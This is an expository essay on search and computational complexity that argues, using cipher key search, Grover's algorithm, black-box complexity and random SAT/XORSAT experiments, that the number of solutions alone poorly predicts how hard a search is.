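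*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) considers problems in which the target can be as small as one likes. Each problem consists of a target of fixed size K and some information the searcher can consult, such as a table of scores, which may be helpful, useless or misleading. Averaged over all combinations of target and information, any algorithm's chance of success per try is K/N, the same as for random sampling. An algorithm can therefore do far better than random sampling on only a small share of problems. The share on which its chance per try is at least q is at most (K/N)/q, just as at most a tenth of a population can earn at least ten times the mean income.

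Suppose an algorithm raises the chance of success per try on the 20-switch panel from one in 1,048,576 to one in 1,024, a gain of 10 bits. It can do this on at most one problem in 1,024. In general, an algorithm can gain b bits on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of problems.

Montañez regards this as an answer to critics who say that real problems are not uniformly distributed, since the favourable problems are few whatever the distribution is. But a small class of problems can still account for most of the ones that people meet. The bound rules out an algorithm that excels on most conceivable problems, while leaving open the possibility of one that excels on nearly all the problems anyone has. He accepts that a solver can do well if the information depends on the target, and he limits how well. When every target of the given size is equally likely, the average chance per try is at most

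(I + 1) / log₂(N/K),

where I is the number of bits that the information carries about the target. If it carries 4 bits about a 20-bit target, the chance is at most 5/20, or one quarter. The limit is generous, since with no information at all it allows one in 20, when the true chance is about one in a million. Still, it gives the count a sensible role: the denominator is the bits of optimisation, and the searcher has to set the available information against it.

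### Searching for a key

Cipher designers try to leave an attacker no better method than trying every key. A key that is wrong in one digit produces gibberish no closer to the message than any other wrong key does. This is not strictly black-box search, because the attacker usually knows exactly how the cipher works, but the designer aims to keep that knowledge from helping.

The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) has a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 building a machine to search them. It tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a competition message after 56 hours. The search ended on 15 July, according to O'Reilly's *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998), a press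 release for a book about the machine.

At that speed the machine would take nine and a half days to test every key, and a little under five days on average to find the right one. It found the key after testing about a quarter of them, which was moderately lucky. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that six months later the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. By the end they were testing 245 billion keys a second, and at that rate the average search would take 41 hours.

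The message that the EFF deciphered in 1998 recommended 128-bit keys, among other lengths. A 128-bit key has 72 more bits than the 56-bit key the EFF's machine found, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 2⁷², about 5 × 10²¹. The 1998 machine would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ years on average to find a 128-bit key, more than four billion times the age of the universe. Key search is one of the few practical fields where people can sensibly forecast how long a search will take by dividing the number of candidates by the speed of the hardware.

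Even here the forecast assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. In the early 1990s the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui found one for DES, a statistical pattern that allowed an attack with much less computing than trying every key. The attack needed about 2⁴³ known pieces of text with their encrypted versions, so exhaustive search remained more practical. Nobody has proved that any cipher of this kind is free of such patterns.

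### The quantum limit

A quantum computer can search an unstructured space faster, using a method Lov Grover published in 1996, and the speedup also depends only on the count. The computer starts in a combination of all N candidates, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. The square of a candidate's amplitude is the probability of finding that candidate when someone reads the result. Each round uses one query to reverse the sign of the target's amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. When there is one target, its amplitude grows by about 2/√N in each early round. An ordinary search without repeats adds only 1/N to the probability of success with each try. The quantum computer needs about 0.79 × √N rounds to bring the target's probability close to 1, or about 0.79 × √(N/K) rounds for K targets, when K is much smaller than N.

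On the 20-switch panel, the average falls from 524,288 tries to about 804 queries. In general, finding a target of b bits takes about 2^(b/2) queries.

Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1997) that no quantum method can do substantially better than a square-root saving on an unstructured space. This limit does not apply when a problem has structure to exploit. Shor's quantum algorithm, for example, uses a repeating pattern in the arithmetic to factor large numbers far faster than a square-root saving would allow.

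For a 128-bit key, Grover's method needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ queries, made one after another. At a billion queries a second, this would take about 460 years. Doubling the key to 256 bits raises the number of queries to about 2.7 × 10³⁸, close to the number of tries an ordinary computer needs for a 128-bit key.

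## Proofs that equal counts can have unequal costs

An attacker who tries a wrong key learns only that it is wrong. Most searchers learn more from a failure, and then N and K no longer determine how many tries the search takes. Computer scientists have proved this without relying on unproven assumptions. On the panel of 20 switches, for example, a better dial can cut the search from half a million tries to two. Problems with equal counts can also need very different amounts of computation when the solver has the whole problem in writing, as with a SAT formula, although some of the proofs rest on conjectures.

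### Twenty switches and several dials

A fair comparison of dials needs the number of tries the best possible searcher would take. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, studied this number under the name black-box complexity. It is the average number of tries that the best method needs on whichever problem in a set suits it worst. The definition needs a set of problems because the best method for a single panel would enter the right setting on the first try. The set here contains 1,048,576 panels, one for each possible right setting, and the searcher does not know which one is on the wall.

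With a lamp and no dial, the black-box complexity is the familiar average of about 524,288 tries. Researchers call this problem Needle.

Adding the dial that shows how many switches are correct makes the problem OneMax. Flipping the switches one at a time then solves it in at most 21 tries, one to start and one for each switch.

Suppose instead that the switches have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 524,288, and that the dial shows the total weight of the correct ones. Each total comes from only one set of switches. A reading of 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, so the switches with those weights are correct. The searcher flips the other 17, and the lamp lights on the second try. The average is exactly 2 − 2⁻²⁰ tries, because the first try has a 2⁻²⁰ chance (about one in a million) of succeeding.

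A dial could also count the correct switches from the left and stop at the first wrong one. If it shows 6, the first six switches are correct and the seventh is wrong, so the searcher flips the seventh. About half of the switches start out wrong and each takes one try to fix, so the search takes 11 tries on average. This problem is called LeadingOnes. The mark for digits before the first repeat in Ord's alternating file worked in much the same way.

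| What the panel shows | Name | Tries for n switches | Tries for 20 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every switch is correct | Needle | (2ⁿ + 1)/2 on average | 524,288 |
| How many switches are correct | OneMax | n + 1 at most | 21 |
| How many are correct before the first wrong one | LeadingOnes | n/2 + 1 on average | 11 |
| Total weight of the correct switches | BinaryValue | 2 − 2⁻ⁿ on average | 2 |

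In every row, N is 2ⁿ, K is 1 and the target is worth n bits. The figures for Needle and BinaryValue are exact minimums. The LeadingOnes method is close to the best possible on large panels, but there are faster methods for OneMax than flipping switches in turn.

The cost also depends on what the searcher knows about the dial. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys the case where the searcher knows the weights but not which switch has which. From the first reading, the searcher can work out which weights belong to correct switches, but not where those switches are. The searcher then flips half of the switches and works out from the change in the reading which weights belong to that half. Five flips of different, suitably chosen halves locate all 20 weights, so seven tries are enough. When the order of the switches is hidden in LeadingOnes,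 the best method needs a number of tries proportional to n log log n, which grows slightly faster than n.

### How many bits a try can give

The number of candidates, N, does set a minimum on the number of tries. If any candidate could be the target and each try has at most k possible results, Droste and colleagues proved that the average search takes at least log_k N − 1 tries, with the logarithm rounded up. In Doerr's informal version of the argument, the searcher needs log₂ N bits to identify the target and gets at most log₂ k bits from each try. The OneMax dial has 21 possible readings and so gives at most 4.4 bits per try. By the proved bound, no method can average fewer than four tries on the 20-switch panel.

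For the lamp alone, the same formula gives a minimum of 19 tries, which is correct but almost useless because the real figure is 524,288. A yes/no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. Here the first try is almost certain to return "no", so it gives the searcher only about 0.00002 bits. The number of tries needed to find a 20-bit target therefore depends on how much information each try provides, which the count does not determine.

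On large OneMax panels, good methods come within about a factor of two of the minimum number of tries. With a million switches, flipping them one at a time can take a million and one tries, while the best strategies need between roughly 50,000 and 100,000. Even random settings chosen in advance do nearly as well, because after enough of them only one target fits all the readings. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied the problem in 1963 as a puzzle about weighing coins.

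Ordinary search programs usually need more tries than these figures. A searcher who flips a random switch each time, instead of working along the row, needs nearly 60 tries on the 20-switch OneMax panel. According to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), most classic evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes and keep the better candidates, take a number of tries proportional to n log n on OneMax. Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, also observe that popular methods typically need more tries than the theoretical minimum on standard test problems. Because black-box complexity is a lower limit for all methods, it can be a poor predictor of how many tries a particular method will need.

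### Simon's safe

The best-known example of informative feedback is much older than this theory. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. It has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations, and a thief who tries them blindly will test about half, or 5 × 10¹⁹, before it opens. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, at about 50 tries each, and open the safe after about 500.

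Each dial takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits to specify, so the whole safe takes 66 bits with or without the clicks. The numbers of tries for each dial add up if the thief can check each dial separately, but multiply if the thief can check only the whole combination. To judge the difficulty of a problem with many parts from an enormous count, we therefore also need to know whether the parts can be checked separately.

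A searcher does not always need a separate signal for each part. For example, 20 numbered cards might have to go into a secret order, with each try scored by the number of pairs in the wrong order. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders, but Droste and colleagues found a method that needs at most 21 tries. The searcher moves the front card to the back. Before the move, that card forms a wrong pair with every card that should come before it, and after the move it forms one with every card that should come after it. The change in the score therefore gives the card's correct place. The searcher repeats this for each card, then lays out the answer.

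### Scores that do not help

Legg objected in 2008 that scores can also mislead. Droste and colleagues analysed a simple case, which researchers call a trap. The score is the number of switches that are on, except at one secret setting, where it is 40. A hill-climber turns on all 20 switches and gets stuck at a score of 20. Although this landscape has at most two peaks, the best possible method averages 524,288 tries, the same as with no scores, because the scores of the other settings carry no information about the secret one.

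Problems of this kind can be hard even without a false peak. A landscape is unimodal if every setting other than the best has a neighbour, one flip away, with a higher score, so a hill-climber always reaches the top eventually. But Droste and colleagues proved that the black-box complexity of unimodal problems grows exponentially with the number of switches. Their proof uses a path that starts with all switches on and wanders at random, one flip at a time. The score rises with each step along the path, and off the path it rises towards the path's start. The path can be exponentially long and still cover so little of the space that a searcher has almost no chance of finding a short cut.

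How someone scores a problem can matter as much as the problem itself. Suppose a planner wants the quickest routes from a depot to each of nine towns, and each candidate is a network of roads that joins all ten places without loops. There are 10⁸ such networks. In the worst case, all but one use a blocked road. If the score is the total travel time, all the wrong networks score infinity, so the planner has nothing to guide the search and tries 50 million networks on average. If the score lists the travel time to each town separately, the planner can keep the parts of a network that work, and the number of tries grows only in proportion to the number of towns.

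All of these results count tries and ignore the work done between them. In the MaxClique problem, for example, a searcher looks for the largest group of people at a party who all know each other. A proposed group scores its size if everyone in it knows everyone else, and zero otherwise. At a party of 100 people, a searcher who tries all 4,950 pairs learns exactly who knows whom, so the 4,951st try can be the answer. But the searcher has to work out that answer first, and no known method is fast for every party. Doerr uses this example to show that a problem may need few tries and still be hard to compute.

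### Problems stated in full

When the solver has all the information from the start, computing steps are a better measure of difficulty than tries. Computer scientists study how the number of steps grows with the problem's size, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³, and in exponential time if it grows like 2ⁿ or another number greater than 1 raised to the power n. When n is 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would take a millisecond for n³ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ.

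A list of 100 names has 100!, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, possible orders, and only one is alphabetical, so identifying it takes about 525 bits of information. Merge sort, a standard method, finds it in at most 573 comparisons. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so any method that works by comparing names needs at least 525 in the worst case. Sorting therefore takes about b comparisons to find a target of b bits, while trying candidates one by one would take exponential time, about 2ᵇ tries.

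Pairing people is another easy problem with an enormous search space. A teacher has to put 100 pupils into rooms of two and knows which pupils are willing to share with each other. There are about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ways to pair 100 people. Mathematicians call a pairing that leaves nobody out a perfect matching. In the tightest cases, only one perfect matching consists entirely of willing pairs, so picking it out from all the possible pairings takes 261 bits of information.

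The teacher can start with any willing pairs and improve the arrangement. For example, Carl and Fay may be left over while Dan and Eve share a room. If Carl is willing to share with Dan, and Fay with Eve, the teacher can split up Dan and Eve and get two pairs instead of one. Longer chains of swaps work in the same way, and if no such chain joins two unpaired pupils, no arrangement can include more pupils. Each improvement adds one pair, so the teacher needs at most 50. In 1965, Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time method for finding the chains.

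SAT with two variables in each condition, as in the host's opening puzzle, is also easy. If Ann stays at home, Bob must come, because one of the two has to. Carol must then stay away, because she and Bob cannot both come. With more guests, the solver sets one variable and follows the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it tries the other value, and if that fails too, no solution exists. If there is no contradiction, the solver can keep the values it has set, because they satisfy every condition that contains any of those variables and leave the other conditions unchanged. This takes time polynomial in the number of guests, even though 100 guests allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists.

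This method no longer works when a condition has three variables. If Ann, Bob or Dan must come and Ann stays at home, the solver still has to choose between Bob and Dan. It may have to make many such choices, and may not discover a bad one until much later. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, although for n variables the best ones take about 1.31ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ. For 100 variables that is a few hundred billion steps, so even these formulas have some structure that a solver can use.

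A fast method for three-variable conditions exists if and only if P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. SAT with three variables per condition is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a computer can translate any other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for these formulas would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

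The number of solutions does not explain why some SAT formulas are harder than others. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that a fast method for SAT formulas with exactly one solution would give a fast randomised method for all of NP. A formula with 100 variables and one solution measures 100 bits, whether its conditions have two variables or three. Formulas with two variables per condition are provably easy to solve, while those with three are hard if a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP holds.

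### Equations over bits

In XORSAT, each condition requires the number of 1s among certain variables to be odd or even. The conditions are equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. Here is a small example with four variables:

a + b + c = 1
b + c + d = 0
a + b + d = 1

Adding the first two equations cancels b and c, which leaves a + d = 1. Adding the first and third leaves c + d = 1 + 1 = 0, so c equals d. The second equation then gives b = 0. Only d remains free, so there are two solutions: a = 1 with the rest 0, or c = d = 1 with the rest 0.

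This procedure is Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for ordinary simultaneous equations. If the system has a solution and r of its equations are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others, it has exactly 2ⁿ⁻ʳ solutions, because each independent equation halves the number of remaining candidates. The target is therefore worth exactly r bits. For a thousand variables and a thousand equations, elimination takes at most about a billion steps, while the search space has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

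Local search does terribly on the same equations. Guidetti and Young (2011), in *Complexity of several constraint satisfaction problems using the heuristic, classical, algorithm, WalkSAT*, tested a program that picks a broken condition at random and flips one of its variables. Sometimes it chooses the variable that breaks the fewest other conditions, and sometimes it chooses at random. They ran it on three NP-complete problems and two versions of XORSAT, with up to 256 variables in some cases, and used only examples with a unique solution. (In one of the NP-complete problems, flipping every bit of a solution gives another, so "unique" there must mean one such pair.)

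The number of flips grew exponentially for all five problems, but at very different rates. After tuning the program, Guidetti and Young found that 100 extra variables multiplied the flips by about 8 for Exact Cover, the easiest problem, and by about 44,000 for the harder version of XORSAT. Both versions of XORSAT were harder for WalkSAT than any of the NP-complete problems, even though XORSAT is the only one of the five with a known polynomial method. These are measurements rather than proofs, but the bits were the same for each problem at a given number of variables, or within one bit for the mirrored pairs.

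The solution can be as simple as Goetz's string of zeros. Anyone who knows the solution can turn it into all zeros by swapping the labels 0 and 1 on some variables. The swap doesn't change how WalkSAT behaves, so the program still takes exponentially long to find the solution.

The harder version has n equations and n variables, with three variables in each equation and each variable in three equations. If there is exactly one solution, then each possible set of broken equations corresponds to exactly one setting of the variables. One setting therefore breaks only the fifth equation. Flipping a variable in that equation repairs it but breaks two others, and flipping any other variable breaks three more. Every flip increases the number of broken equations, so a hill-climber gets stuck with one equation still broken. There are n settings like this, one for each equation. A hill-climber also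 gets stuck at any setting that breaks several equations with no variables in common, and there are vastly more of those.

WalkSAT can leave a dead end because it sometimes accepts a worse setting. Bellitti, Ricci-Tersenghi and Scardicchio (2021), in *Entropic barriers as a reason for hardness*, found that local methods struggle mainly because few useful routes lead out, and less because of how many extra equations they must break on the way. Quantum annealing, which uses quantum effects to look for settings that break few equations, has a similar difficulty. *Adiabatic Quantum Computing* (2016), a review of such methods, describes this kind of XORSAT as "glassy without being hard to solve". Physicists call a system glassy when it keeps settling into poor states, as molten glass does when it sets without forming a crystal.

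The time local methods take to find a solution can jump even when the number of solutions changes smoothly. For random equations with three variables each, *Solving satisfiability problems by fluctuations* puts the jump at 0.818 equations per variable. Below that ratio, the solutions form one large cluster and local methods usually find one quickly. Between 0.818 and 0.918, solutions still exist, but they fall into exponentially many separate clusters, and even the best local methods get stuck. With a thousand variables, a system has about 2¹⁹⁰ solutions at a ratio of 0.81, which corresponds to 810 bits, and about 2¹⁷⁰ solutions at 0.83, which corresponds to 830 bits. The extra 20 bits do not explain the jump, since systems far below the threshold can differ by hundreds of bits and remain easy.

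*Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem* (Yung, 2024) proves part of this for algorithms that set the variables one at a time and look only at equations within a fixed distance of the current variable. Between the two thresholds, the simplest algorithm of this kind almost always fails on large systems with at least nine variables per equation. With at least 13, so does any algorithm of this kind that calculates a variable's odds correctly when the nearby equations contain no loops. Yung expects the same for three variables per equation, but has not proved it. Below the clustering threshold, another method almost always succeeds in time proportional to n. Gaussian elimination works on both sides of that threshold, so the difficulty depends on the method as well as on the equations.

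### When solutions are plentiful

A large target fraction guarantees that a problem is easy if the solver can check candidates quickly and draw them at random. For example, about one in 230 numbers of 100 digits is prime, so anyone who wants such a prime can test random numbers of that length until one passes. But nobody has proved that a method without random draws can always find a prime of a given length in polynomial time.

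A large K does not help if N is far larger. Suppose we are given 100 different 28-digit numbers and must find two different groups of them with the same total. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible groups, but every total is below 10³⁰. Since there are more groups than possible totals, at least two groups must share a total, by the pigeonhole principle.

The same argument guarantees at least 2.7 × 10²⁹ pairs of groups with equal totals, out of about 8 × 10⁵⁹ pairs altogether. The target is therefore at most about 101 bits, far fewer than the 261 bits of the teacher's tightest pairing problem. Storing totals until one repeats is faster than testing random pairs, and takes a few times 10¹⁵ totals. But the count of totals needed doubles with every two numbers added to the original list, if the numbers also grow longer to match, and nobody knows a polynomial method. So this problem may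 be hard even though it has more than 10²⁹ solutions and the teacher's easy problem has only one.

Christos Papadimitriou defined a class for problems of this type in 1994. They are unlikely to be NP-complete in the usual sense. If one were, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof that a computer could check quickly, which most researchers doubt. So a proof that P ≠ NP would probably not show that finding equal totals is hard.

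The best evidence for hardness comes from cryptography. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns any file into a fingerprint of 256 bits. There are 2⁵¹² files of 512 bits, so on average 2²⁵⁶ of them share each fingerprint. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, despite strong incentives to find them. Like the long record of attacks on ciphers, these failed attempts are evidence of hardness but don't prove it.

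### When the count is harder to find than the solution

So far K has come from a formula or a guarantee. For an ordinary problem someone has to compute it, which can be harder than solving the problem. In 1979 Valiant proved that counting perfect matchings is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any SAT formula, even when the people form two groups and each pair must take one person from each. A polynomial-time method for counting the teacher's possible room plans would therefore also determine whether any SAT formula has a solution, and P would equal NP. Edmonds's method, however, finds one of the room plans in polynomial time.

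In SAT with two variables per condition, a solver can also find a solution easily by following consequences, but Valiant showed that counting all the solutions is as hard as counting matchings. For XORSAT, elimination gives both the solutions and their number. Using K to forecast how much computation a search will need may therefore take more computation than the search itself, and there is no general way to tell whether it will from the fact that the problem is easy to solve.

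The forecaster doesn't need an exact count, because an error of a factor of two in K changes the score by only one bit. In 2004, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a polynomial-time method that uses random sampling to estimate the number of perfect matchings between two groups to any desired accuracy. For two-variable SAT, no polynomial-time method can give even a rough estimate in the worst case, again assuming a slightly stronger version of P ≠ NP.

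### Worst cases and ordinary ones

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial method for an NP-complete problem must fail on some examples. The theorem does not show how common those examples are, or whether anyone would meet them in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether such results limit what machines can do, collects cases in which people routinely solve supposedly intractable problems. Engineers use SAT solvers to check computer security, and researchers have found the shortest round trip through 85,900 places. The number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits.

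Accepting a slightly worse answer can help even more. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, the essay cites a route that by 2007 was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Routes this close to the shortest far outnumber the shortest ones, but they are still a minute fraction of all routes, and random sampling would never have found one. The methods that found the cited route exploit the geometry of the map.

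If a few XORSAT equations contain errors, so that no setting satisfies them all, elimination no longer finds the setting that satisfies the most. *On the approximability of random-hypergraph MAX-3-XORSAT problems with quantum algorithms* (2023) attributes the failure of other classical methods to the many poor dead ends, and notes that these also make it hard to find a good approximate answer. Tossing a coin for each variable satisfies half of the equations on average. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to satisfy 51 per cent of them, even when some setting satisfies 99 per cent.

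## Experiments with solvers: does the number of solutions predict running time?

Proofs show that problems with the same number of solutions can take very different amounts of computation to solve, but these proofs use problems chosen or built to make that point. To test how well the number of solutions predicts running time on less carefully selected problems, researchers generate hundreds of them at random, count the solutions of each one and run a solver on it. Much of this work dates from the 1990s and uses random 3-SAT.

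### The peak in random SAT

A program makes a random 3-SAT formula one condition at a time. For each condition it picks three different variables, then tosses a coin for each to decide which value would satisfy the condition. With 100 variables, N is 2¹⁰⁰ however many conditions there are. Each condition rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 7/8. For n variables and m conditions, the average number of solutions is therefore

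2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

With 100 variables and two conditions per variable, the number of solutions is about 2⁶¹, so the target measures 39 bits. At 4.26 conditions per variable, the number is about 2¹⁸ and the target measures 82 bits. The target keeps shrinking as the program adds conditions, so running time would keep rising if rarer targets were always harder to hit.

Running time rises and then falls as added conditions reduce the number of solutions. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) reported that typical cases of many NP-complete problems are easy, and that the hard ones occur near a critical value of some measurable quantity. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) found such a value for random 3-SAT, using a backtracking solver, which sets variables one at a time and undoes a choice when it meets a contradiction.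 Formulas with few or many conditions were easy for the solver. The hardest had about 4.3 conditions per variable, the ratio at which about half of all random formulas have a solution.

This comparison does not fairly test whether the number of solutions predicts running time, because most formulas beyond the peak have no solutions. For those formulas, the solver has to prove that no solution exists instead of finding one. Clark, Frank and colleagues avoided this problem in *Local Search and the Number of Solutions* (1996) by discarding every formula without a solution. They then ran GSAT, a local search that repeatedly flips whichever variable leaves the most conditions satisfied and restarts from a random setting after a fixed number of flips.

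They tested 1,000 solvable formulas with 100 variables at each number of conditions. Of the random formulas generated, 99.3 per cent were solvable at 380 conditions, about half at 430, and a tenth at 460. The median amount of search GSAT needed peaked at 440 conditions and then fell, even though solvable formulas with more conditions tend to have fewer solutions. Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000), in *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, found the same rise and fall for local search on problems built to have a solution.

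The average number of solutions is also a poor guide to how many solutions any one formula has. At 430 conditions, half of the formulas have no solutions, but a minority have so many that the average is nearly 150,000. A fair test therefore has to count the solutions of each formula separately.

### Holding the number of solutions fixed

The usual explanation for the peak in running time is that adding conditions has two opposing effects. It removes solutions, which makes the search harder, but it also lets a backtracking solver detect and abandon bad choices sooner. The loss of solutions matters more at first. Once hardly any solutions are left, only the second effect remains and the running time falls.

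Mammen and Hogg tested this explanation in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* (1997) by comparing problems that all have the same number of solutions. If the explanation is right, only the second effect is at work among these problems, so adding conditions should make them steadily easier.

Most of their problems had 10 variables with three possible values each, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings, few enough to check every one. Each condition forbade one pair of values for two of the variables. With no restriction on the number of solutions, the theory worked well. It predicted a peak at about 83 conditions, where the average number of solutions falls to one, and the measured peak was at about 85.

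They then kept only problems with exactly one solution, which all score about 16 bits on the solution-space measure. They usually had 1,000 problems for each number of conditions, and they solved each problem 100 times. As the number of conditions increased, the median solving effort still rose to a peak and then fell. The same happened for problems with no solution. With only 30 conditions, fewer than one random problem in a million had no solution, and each one took about six hours to find.

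The explanation also failed for larger solvable problems, which had 20 variables. The effort needed to solve them peaked at about 180 conditions, when the median problem still had four solutions. Beyond that point, the effort fell even though the number of solutions continued to drop.

All these searches used dynamic backtracking, which can return to a choice that contributed to a contradiction without discarding unrelated later work. Mammen and Hogg also tried the simpler chronological method, which always undoes the latest choice first. With this method, the search effort on the same unsolvable problems had no peak and fell steadily as conditions were added. So the loosely constrained problems were easy only for a solver that could exploit something about them.

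Mammen and Hogg suggested that this was the size of the smallest unsolvable part of the problem. Suppose someone has to colour a map of 100 countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and four of the countries all border one another. Those four make the map impossible to colour. A solver that concentrates on them finds this out quickly, but one that keeps recolouring the other 96 may take a very long time. Mammen and Hogg call such a part a minimal unsolvable subproblem, because removing any of its variables (here, the countries) would make it solvable.

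When an unsolvable problem has few conditions, they have to be concentrated on a few variables, so the unsolvable part is small. With more conditions, they can be spread out, and the smallest unsolvable part tends to be larger. With very many, small contradictions appear throughout the problem, and the smallest unsolvable part shrinks again. In the 10-variable problems, the size of this part and the search effort peaked at the same number of conditions, about 40 for one way of generating the problems and 60 for the other. Even among problems with the same number of conditions, those with a larger smallest unsolvable part took more search effort on average.

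This is good evidence about small unsolvable problems, but extending it to solvable ones is only a conjecture, though a reasonable one. A bad early choice leaves the solver with an unsolvable subproblem, and it must detect this before it can backtrack. The running time then depends on how long the solver takes to detect its mistakes, which cannot be inferred from the number of solutions.

Rare problems can also differ greatly from the average pattern. In *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap*, Gent and Walsh (1994) looked at a region where problems have relatively few conditions and most are solvable, and found some that were orders of magnitude harder than those at the usual peak. Some of this difficulty depends on the solver. Mammen and Hogg cite later work in which a backtracking program that learned from its contradictions changed the work needed for such unsolvable problems by many orders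 of magnitude.

### Letting the number of solutions vary

Mammen and Hogg showed that search effort can change while the number of solutions, K, stays the same. Clark and colleagues asked whether problems with more solutions are easier when the number of conditions is about the same.

Formulas with more solutions are usually easier to solve, at least for local search. For 1,000 solvable 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 430 conditions, the correlation between the logarithm of the search effort of GSAT, a local search solver, and the logarithm of the number of solutions was −0.77. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship.) The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so the number of solutions accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in effort on these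 logarithmic scales.

Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in problems with 20 variables and ten possible values for each, using a local search called MC-log that sometimes accepts a worse setting. Across all the problems, the correlation between the number of solutions and search effort was −0.79. Some of that correlation comes from comparing loose problems, which have many solutions, with tight ones. Among problems of equal tightness, it was −0.56 for the loosest, −0.70 near the point where half the problems are solvable, and only −0.28 for the tightest. When solutions were few, problems with the same number of them could differ in search effort by a factor of nearly a thousand.

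For one of the best backtracking solvers of the time, the correlation was only −0.21, so the number of solutions accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the effort needed to find the first one. The number of solutions can therefore predict effort fairly well for one kind of solver but very poorly for another, even on the same type of problem.

The slopes of the fitted lines show that, for problems near the half-solvable point, extra solutions helped MC-log and GSAT much less than they would help random sampling. Ten times as many solutions would cut the running time of random sampling to a tenth. On the fitted lines, the same increase cut MC-log's running time to about a quarter and GSAT's to a little over a third.

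These results support the weaker claim, that rarer solutions are usually harder to find, for local search on random problems of similar tightness. They don't support it when tightness also varies, because as tightness increases past the difficulty peak, solvable problems have fewer solutions but become easier to solve.

### Variables that every solution shares

*Backbone Fragility and the Local Search Cost Peak* (2000), by Singer, Gent and Smaill, explains some of this. The backbone of a solvable problem is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. In the earlier example of XORSAT with four variables, b is 0 in both solutions and the other three variables differ, so the backbone contains only b.

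Andrew Parkes had earlier found that random 3-SAT formulas with few conditions have small backbones or none. Formulas in which 75 to 95 per cent of the variables belong to the backbone quickly become common near 4.3 conditions per variable, and these are harder for WalkSAT, the local search program that did badly on XORSAT. But among formulas with backbones of the same size, WalkSAT's running time fell as the number of conditions rose, and Singer and colleagues wanted to know why.

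They collected 1,000 formulas, all with 100 variables, for each of several backbone sizes and numbers of conditions. They counted each formula's solutions and ran WalkSAT on it 1,000 times. The table gives the correlations with the logarithm of the median number of flips, at 4.29 conditions per variable.

| Variables in the backbone | Logarithm of number of solutions | Distance to nearest solution | Backbone robustness |
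|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.78 | 0.96 | −0.19 |
| 50 | −0.69 | 0.89 | −0.39 |
| 90 | −0.06 | 0.76 | −0.53 |

The number of solutions predicts running time well when the backbone is small and hardly at all when it is large. Singer and colleagues suggest that the program satisfies a small backbone easily and then has to search the remaining settings for a solution, so running time depends on how common solutions are there. When the backbone is large, all the solutions lie close together and the hard part is reaching that region, so having more solutions inside it helps very little.

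Part of the drop in the correlation may come from the narrower range of solution counts. With 90 of the 100 variables fixed, a formula can have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 solutions, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. But the slope also fell. Ten times as many solutions reduced the number of flips by about 36 per cent for the small backbones and by about 13 per cent for the large ones.

Distance to the nearest solution tracked running time much more closely. WalkSAT usually reaches a setting with five or fewer broken conditions quickly, then wanders among similar settings for the rest of the search. Singer and colleagues measured how many variables would have to change to turn the first such setting into the nearest solution. Each extra variable lengthened the search by about a fifth, so a dozen made it about ten times as long. This is more an explanation than a forecast, because measuring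 the distance requires knowing where the solutions are.

They attributed the distance to what they called backbone fragility. In a fragile formula, removing a few conditions at random frees a large part of the backbone. WalkSAT can then satisfy all but a few conditions with settings far from any solution. They measured the opposite property, robustness, by deleting conditions at random until the backbone had shrunk by at least half, then averaging the number of deletions over many trials. Among formulas with large backbones, the more robust ones were easier to solve. Extra conditions make the backbone more robust by fixing each value in several independent ways, which would explain why WalkSAT's running time falls beyond the peak.

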